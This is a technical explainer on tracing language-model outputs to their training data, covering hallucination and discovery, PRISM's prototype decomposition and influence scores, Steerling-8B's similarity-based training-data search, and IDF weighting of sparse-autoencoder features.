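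True text can also support a false answer. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes how a frequent pairing in the pretraining corpus can outweigh the evidence in a prompt. Suppose a prompt introduces a living painter called Jacques David, from Lyon, and asks for his birthplace. The corpus pairs "Jacques", "David" and "painter" with "Paris" far more often than with "Lyon", which makes the model more likely to answer "Paris". Accurate pages about the famous David may well have influenced that answer, even though the prompt is about a different man.

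How much missing support matters depends on the kind of fact. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, use a distinction from earlier work between arbitrary and systematic facts. An arbitrary fact, such as *The Shining* coming out in 1977, can only be learned from a record. Anyone who understands decimals can work out a systematic fact such as 2.345754 being less than 8.754, even if no one has ever written it down. A birthplace is arbitrary, so if a model names one and no passage supports it, the model is probably guessing. If the output is arithmetic, a missing source is almost no evidence that the model guessed.

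*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) estimates how much guessing to expect on arbitrary facts by deriving a lower bound on errors from the share of questions that appear exactly once in the training data. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If you have read 1,000 statements of people's birthplaces and 200 of them concern someone mentioned only once, then roughly 20% of the next statements will concern someone you haven't read about before. A model that keeps producing such statements at realistic rates and never declines to answer will have to invent about that share of them. The estimate applies to a whole class of facts and doesn't identify which answers are invented.

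Uzunoglu and colleagues point out that discoveries, like these inventions, are found among outputs with little support in the training text, because a discovery is by definition a true statement that the training data lacks. While they were working on the study, frontier models contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim in algebra, and no search of the training text could have found a source for that counterexample.

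They tested the idea in materials science and genomics. They trained models on datasets with different shares of facts that appear only once, then checked whether the models could produce results that became known only after the models' original training data ended. In both fields, a higher share of these facts led to more discoveries.

It should also lead to more errors. If γ is the average chance that a plausible statement the model produces beyond its training data is true, the model will make γ/(1 − γ) discoveries for every false statement. This means one discovery per false statement at γ = 0.5, and one for every four false statements at γ = 0.2. Since neither the discoveries nor the false statements have a source in the corpus, the only way to tell them apart is to check the claim itself, for example by making the material and measuring it.

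## Models built to expose related training text: PRISM and Steerling-8B

The tracing methods described so far work on language models that were not designed for tracing. Guide Labs, a company that makes interpretable language models, instead builds links to training text into the model. PRISM (Prototypes for Interpretable Sequence Modeling), which Ley and colleagues at Guide Labs and Harvard described in July 2026, splits each prediction into contributions from learned patterns called prototypes. Each prototype stands for a cluster of similar contexts in the training text. Steerling-8B, a larger model, comes with a search for training passages that resemble its output.

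### One PRISM prediction, step by step

Ley and colleagues explain PRISM with a small model they trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The prompt is an unfinished sentence in which a boy named Timmy learns that a broken thing can be "fixed with a little". The model gives high probability to "help", "bit", "glue", "love" and "patience" as the next word.

An ordinary transformer reads the prompt and ends with a hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the context. Each prototype is a list of the same length. PRISM then

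1. computes the cosine similarity between the hidden state and every prototype, and sets negative values to zero;
2. keeps the most similar prototypes, here 16 of them, and ignores the rest;
3. multiplies each of the 16 by its similarity and adds them up, which gives an approximate copy of the hidden state;
4. subtracts the copy from the hidden state and calls what is left the residual;
5. works out how much each prototype and the residual add to every token's logit, the raw score that determines its probability.

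As a formula, with z for the hidden state, r for the residual, pᵢ for a prototype and aᵢ for its similarity,

logits = Wz = Wr + Σ aᵢ (Wpᵢ)

W is the table that turns a hidden state into one logit per token. The product Wpᵢ doesn't depend on the prompt, so each prototype always favours the same tokens. The paper shows four of the 16 active prototypes for the sentence about Timmy:

| Prototype | Kind of continuation | Tokens it favours |
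|---|---|---|
| 605 | Stock phrases | bit |
| 76 | Practical action | help, work, fix |
| 884 | Repair in an abstract sense | love, care, kindness, effort, creativity |
| 497 | Support from other people | help, love, patience |

"Help" gets most of its support from prototypes 76 and 497, and "bit" from prototype 605.

An invented example with two numbers per list shows the arithmetic. Let the hidden state be (3, 4) and the prototypes A = (4, 0), B = (0, 5) and C = (−2, 1). Their cosine similarities are 0.6, 0.8 and −0.18, so C drops out. The copy is 0.6 × A + 0.8 × B = (2.4, 4), which leaves a residual of (0.6, 0). If W has the row (1, 0.5) for "help" and (−0.5, 1) for "bit", the logits break down like this:

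| Part | "help" | "bit" | "help" minus "bit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4 | −1.2 | +3.6 |
| B | 2.0 | 4.0 | −2.0 |
| Residual | 0.6 | −0.3 | +0.9 |
| Total | 5.0 | 2.5 | +2.5 |

The differences in the last column determine how likely "help" is relative to "bit", because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. B adds 2.0 to "help" but more to "bit", so it makes "help" less likely relative to "bit". The total difference of 2.5 makes "help" about 12 times as likely as "bit".

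The totals equal what an ordinary model would get by multiplying the hidden state by W, so splitting the hidden state never changes a prediction. The parts would add up correctly even with random prototypes, because the residual makes up the difference. The breakdown is informative only if the residual is small and the prototypes correspond to something in the training text.

### What ties a prototype to training text

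PRISM gets both properties from extra terms in its training loss. One penalises the residual. Another pulls each prototype towards the nearest hidden state in the current batch of training text, and a third pulls each hidden state towards its nearest prototype, so that the prototypes become the centres of clusters.

In the TinyStories model, the average similarity between a prototype and its nearest context was 0.18 without the clustering terms and 0.99 with them. The token-prediction loss barely rose, from 1.244 to 1.251. For the word "cake" in "she made a big, yummy cake", the prototype that contributed most favoured "tiger", "gorilla", "child" and "dancer" in the model without clustering, and "cake", "pastry" and "batter" in the model with clustering.

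Clustering works best when it is part of training from the start. When Ley and colleagues fitted prototypes to an already trained TinyStories model, the average similarity reached only 0.47. PRISM is therefore much more useful for building a traceable model than for tracing an existing one.

After training, a program runs the model over the training text and records the contexts most similar to each prototype. *PRISM* (Ley and Adebayo, 2025), an earlier account of the system, reports that the similarities settled after about 1% of the training data. To trace a token, the program looks up the recorded contexts for the prototypes that were active. This requires no gradients or search, and adds almost no computation to generating the token. For prototype 884, the lookup returns story passages about care, love, effort and creativity.

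The lookup is fast but coarse. The largest PRISM model has 1.6 billion parameters and 16,384 prototypes, of which 32 are active for each token. Across 10 billion training tokens, the average prototype is active about 20 million times, and the program shows only a few of those contexts. One prototype that completes place names favours "Francisco", "Diego" and "Antonio", and one of its recorded contexts is "The Riverwalk in San".

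For "Jacques-Louis David was born in the city of", the active prototypes would probably represent cities and birthplaces in general, and the recorded contexts would be about other people. They could help explain why the model produced a city name, but not why it produced Paris rather than Lyon.

Because prototypes feed directly into the logits, one can also change their weights to see how the output changes. Ley and colleagues trained a small controller to do this on multiple-choice questions. One question was what an incandescent bulb produces more of than an LED does, and the model's original answer was "white light". The controller weakened a prototype for colour and brightness and strengthened two for electricity and heat, which changed the answer to the correct one, "heat". The lookup then returned a web page explaining that such bulbs turn much of their electricity into heat.

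This confirms that the prototypes affect the answer, but not that the model learned the fact from the web page. The program picked the page because it activates the same prototypes, and nobody retrained the model without it.

### What a large residual means

If the residual supplies most of a token's logit, the prototypes and the contexts they point to explain little of the prediction. The residual's share of the logit therefore shows when PRISM's contexts are a poor guide. TF-IDF provides no such check because it doesn't use the model.

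The residual was usually the smaller part in the TinyStories model, but when Ley and colleagues removed it, the loss rose by 0.64, which means the probability of the correct token fell by almost half on average. Removing the prototypes raised the loss by 8.1 and divided that probability by about 3,200.

A token with a large residual can still have support in the training text, because the model learned W and everything that produces the residual from the same text as the prototypes. Ley and Adebayo kept the residual so that rare tokens, and tokens that depend closely on the prompt, would not have to fit the prototypes. A quotation the model has memorised could have a large residual because it resembles no large cluster of contexts, even though the exact sentence appears many times in the corpus.

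Conversely, the residual can be small even when the corpus doesn't support the claim. Suppose a model gives a birthplace for a painter it has invented. The sentence looks like thousands of real sentences about painters, so prototypes for birthplaces and French cities might account for nearly all of the logit. The residual would then be small, although no training passage mentions the painter. Checking whether the corpus supports the claim still requires searching it for the painter's name.

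### An influence score for the prototypes

The lookup does not use the token that came next in each training context. Ley and colleagues use an influence function that covers only the prototypes to rank training sequences for a particular token. It estimates how training on a sequence would move the prototypes and how that would change the token's log-probability, with the rest of the model held fixed.

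This makes the training gradients small enough to store. At each position in the training text, only the active prototypes have a gradient. If y is the token that came next, the gradient for an active prototype i is

aᵢ × (average row of W − row of W for y)

where the average weights each token's row by the probability that the prototypes alone would give it. A program needs to store only the active prototypes, their similarities, the next token and a short summary of the predicted probabilities. There is also a part of the gradient that comes from the clustering terms, which the program handles with a few more stored numbers.

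The clustering also simplifies the curvature, because fewer prototypes are active together. If prototypes never interacted, one could divide each prototype's part of the score by a single curvature value, as in the two-parameter example at the start. Parameters in an ordinary model interact too much for this. The condition number of the table of prototype interactions, which measures how much inverting the table can amplify errors, fell from 62 million without clustering to 456 with the strongest clustering. Ley and colleagues therefore use one curvature value per prototype in the fast version of their score.

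That value increases with the number of training tokens for which the prototype is the nearest one. Dividing by it gives common prototypes less weight and rare ones more, much as IDF does with words.

They tested the score on a PRISM model with 124 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, with five query contexts and four to eight target tokens for each. There were three main results:

- The fast score kept about 80% of the sequences that the full calculation over the prototypes had placed in the top 5%.
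- Its rankings overlapped considerably with those of EK-FAC. The overlap was larger with the curvature values than without them.
- It was 470 times faster than EK-FAC per query on the same GPU. Without stored records, the prototype score was only about twice as fast, so nearly all of the gain comes from storage.

The 80% measures agreement between two versions of PRISM's score. It shows that the shortcut loses little, but not whether either version is correct. The speed figure also excludes the pass over the training text that creates the records.

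Ley and colleagues treat EK-FAC as a strong reference but not as ground truth. This is sensible because EK-FAC performed weakly in the retraining tests by Luo and colleagues. Agreement with EK-FAC on five children's-story prompts is therefore weak evidence of influence.

The paper leaves retraining tests for later work. Their results could well differ from the score, because retraining also changes the layers that produce the hidden state, and these layers determine which prototypes are active. Grosse and colleagues found influence spread about equally across all layers of a network. If PRISM models are similar, a score that covers only the output end misses most of the influence. A passage from which the lower layers learned who Jacques-Louis David was could strongly influence the prediction of "Paris" and still get a low score.

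### The cost in accuracy

Ley and colleagues compared PRISM with ordinary models that had the same transformer and the same amount of training text. The scores are averages over seven standard tests, mostly of reading comprehension and common sense:

| Training text | Parameters | Ordinary model | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu, 10 billion tokens | 124 million | 44.2% | 42.9% |
| FineWeb-Edu, 10 billion tokens | 350 million | 46.2% | 44.9% |
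| FineWeb-Edu, 10 billion tokens | 760 million | 47.4% | 45.2% |
| FineWeb-Edu, 10 billion tokens | 1.6 billion | 48.9% | 49.0% |
| Nemotron-CC, 10 billion tokens | 1.6 billion | 49.7% | 47.3% |

The largest gap is 2.4 points. All the tests are multiple choice, and guessing would average about 36%, so that is about a sixth of the ordinary model's lead over guessing. PRISM closed this gap only after training on 50 billion tokens, five times as many. The tie on FineWeb-Edu comes from a later run with better settings than the smaller PRISM models had, so it may be partly due to tuning. PRISM was also worse at predicting held-out text in all five comparisons.

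In a model with 1.6 billion parameters, the prototypes add 1.7% to the model's size and slow training to 97% of normal speed. The loss in accuracy must come from the extra training terms, since splitting a given hidden state into prototypes and a residual doesn't alter the prediction.

### Steerling-8B and its index

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model with eight billion parameters, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. It fills in masked tokens a block at a time instead of strictly predicting the next one. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the averages for similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

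Like PRISM, the model splits its hidden state into parts that add up to the logits. Its parts are about 33,000 concepts with names, a larger set of concepts without names, and a residual. One can therefore calculate exactly how much a concept such as "electricity" added to a token's logit. But the concepts don't lead to particular training passages. For those, Steerling-8B uses a separate search:

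1. The program cuts the model's reply into chunks, which are typically a few sentences long.
2. It runs each chunk through Steerling-8B and averages the internal representations of its tokens into one list of 4,096 numbers.
3. A small network converts this list into 1,024 numbers that are comparable with the embeddings of a different model, a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B.
4. The program searches an index of training chunks, which the Qwen model has already embedded, and returns those with the highest cosine similarity.

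The index covers about 11 billion chunks. The program compresses each embedding from 4,096 bytes to 64 and groups similar ones, so it compares a query with only a small fraction of them. The index takes up 808 gigabytes, or about 73 bytes per chunk. By comparison, the compressed gradients that Chang and colleagues stored for C4 took up about 240,000 bytes per passage.

Step 3 largely removes Steerling-8B from the calculation. Madsen and colleagues trained the small network so that its output for a chunk would match the Qwen embedding of the same chunk. If the match were perfect, the search would give the same results as embedding the text with Qwen and never running Steerling-8B, so a person who typed the same paragraph would get the same training passages. TF-IDF has the same limitation because it also uses only the text.

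Madsen and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They write that data attribution, unlike concept attribution, "does not derive its scores from the model's own computation", and that they make no claim about influence. They chose similarity because the curvature calculation for influence functions would be intractable at this scale. They also argue that similarity scores are meaningful when the scores reflect the model's own representation. They say that using the same encoder for search and prediction guarantees this, but their index uses a different encoder.

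Their evaluation covers only the compression. They used 1,000 chunks from the index as queries, and 96.8% of them appeared in their own top ten results. This shows that the compressed index is a good substitute for an exact search. But an index of random numbers could also pass the test, because a chunk only has to match itself. The test doesn't measure whether the passages retrieved for a new reply are relevant, or whether they influenced that reply.

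Influence is the more doubtful of the two, because similarity retrieval was worse than gradient methods at finding influential examples in the experiment by Li, Le and colleagues.

Guide Labs made a stronger claim in its release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), which introduced "the first interpretable model that can trace any token it generates" to its context, to concepts and to its training data. The claim about training data is misleading because the search finds similar text, not the text a token came from. The search also works on whole chunks, so every token in a chunk gets the same list of passages. Replacing "Paris" with "Lyon" in a 140-token chunk about David would probably change the averaged query very little. The company's later web summary, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, more accurately refers to "the training data the output most resembles".

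### Rarity weights on learned features

PRISM and Steerling-8B match text by learned representations, so passages can match without sharing words. But some learned features, like some words, are so common that a match on them means almost nothing. Spärck Jones's 1972 method of giving less weight to words that appear in more documents also works for learned features.

Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, applied it to the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite a model's hidden state as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary. Unlike PRISM's prototypes, these features come from a model that has already been trained. They used Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, and a dictionary of 131,072 features, most of which have a short, automatically generated description such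 as "fees and payment structures".

Their task was to match items that mean the same thing in different systems. For example, given a mathematical statement written for the proof checker Lean, the program had to find the same statement written for another proof checker. The researchers averaged each feature's activity over an item's tokens, multiplied it by the feature's IDF, and ranked the candidates by cosine similarity. The IDF is log(N / (1 + n)), where N is the number of items and n is the number in which the feature is active. With 1,000 items, a feature active in nine of them gets a weight of 4.6, and one active in all of them gets a weight of about zero.

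These are the mean reciprocal ranks for matching Lean statements, where "dense" means the model's ordinary hidden states:

| Target system | Dense | Features without IDF | Features with IDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isabelle | 0.912 | 0.882 | 0.961 |
| HOL Light | 0.539 | 0.493 | 0.898 |
| Metamath | 0.210 | 0.095 | 0.661 |

The study covered five other kinds of system, including computer code, database tables and medical vocabularies. Without IDF, the features did worse than the dense representation in 15 of 18 comparisons and were at most 0.012 better in the other three. With IDF, they did better in all 18. Random features with IDF weights did worse than the dense representation on every task, so weighting by rarity wasn't enough on its own.

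Individual matches show why. One feature, described as "mathematical or programming notation", is active on 99% of tokens in ordinary text. In the correct matches that Yang and colleagues examined, it was among the five largest contributions 99% of the time without IDF and never with IDF.

In one case, the program had to match the Chinese word for "fee" with the English phrase "fee for conference". The dense representation ranked the phrase 13th, and the unweighted features ranked it 40th. With IDF weighting, the features ranked it first, and the feature for fees and payments supplied 88% of the similarity. TF-IDF on words would have given this pair a score of zero.

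Learned features can also be used in an ordinary search index. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (Park, Kim and Ko, 2025) applies the BM25 formula to them, treating each feature as a word and its activity as the term frequency. On MS MARCO, a collection of web search questions, the mean reciprocal rank within the top ten was 0.183 for ordinary BM25, 0.368 for the feature version, and 0.411 for the neural search model that supplied the features. A smaller version, with about 23 features per passage compared with 39 words for BM25, scored 0.343 and needed slightly less computation than BM25. Much of the feature versions' advantage over BM25 comes from the neural search model, which was trained on search data, while BM25 needs no training.

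Both studies tested whether their methods retrieve matching items or relevant passages, but neither checked whether training on the retrieved text would change a model's output. Testing that influence would require a model with public training text, and Google has not released Gemma 2's. Yang and colleagues also included a correct match for every query among the candidates, so their results don't show how the method behaves when a corpus contains no correct match.
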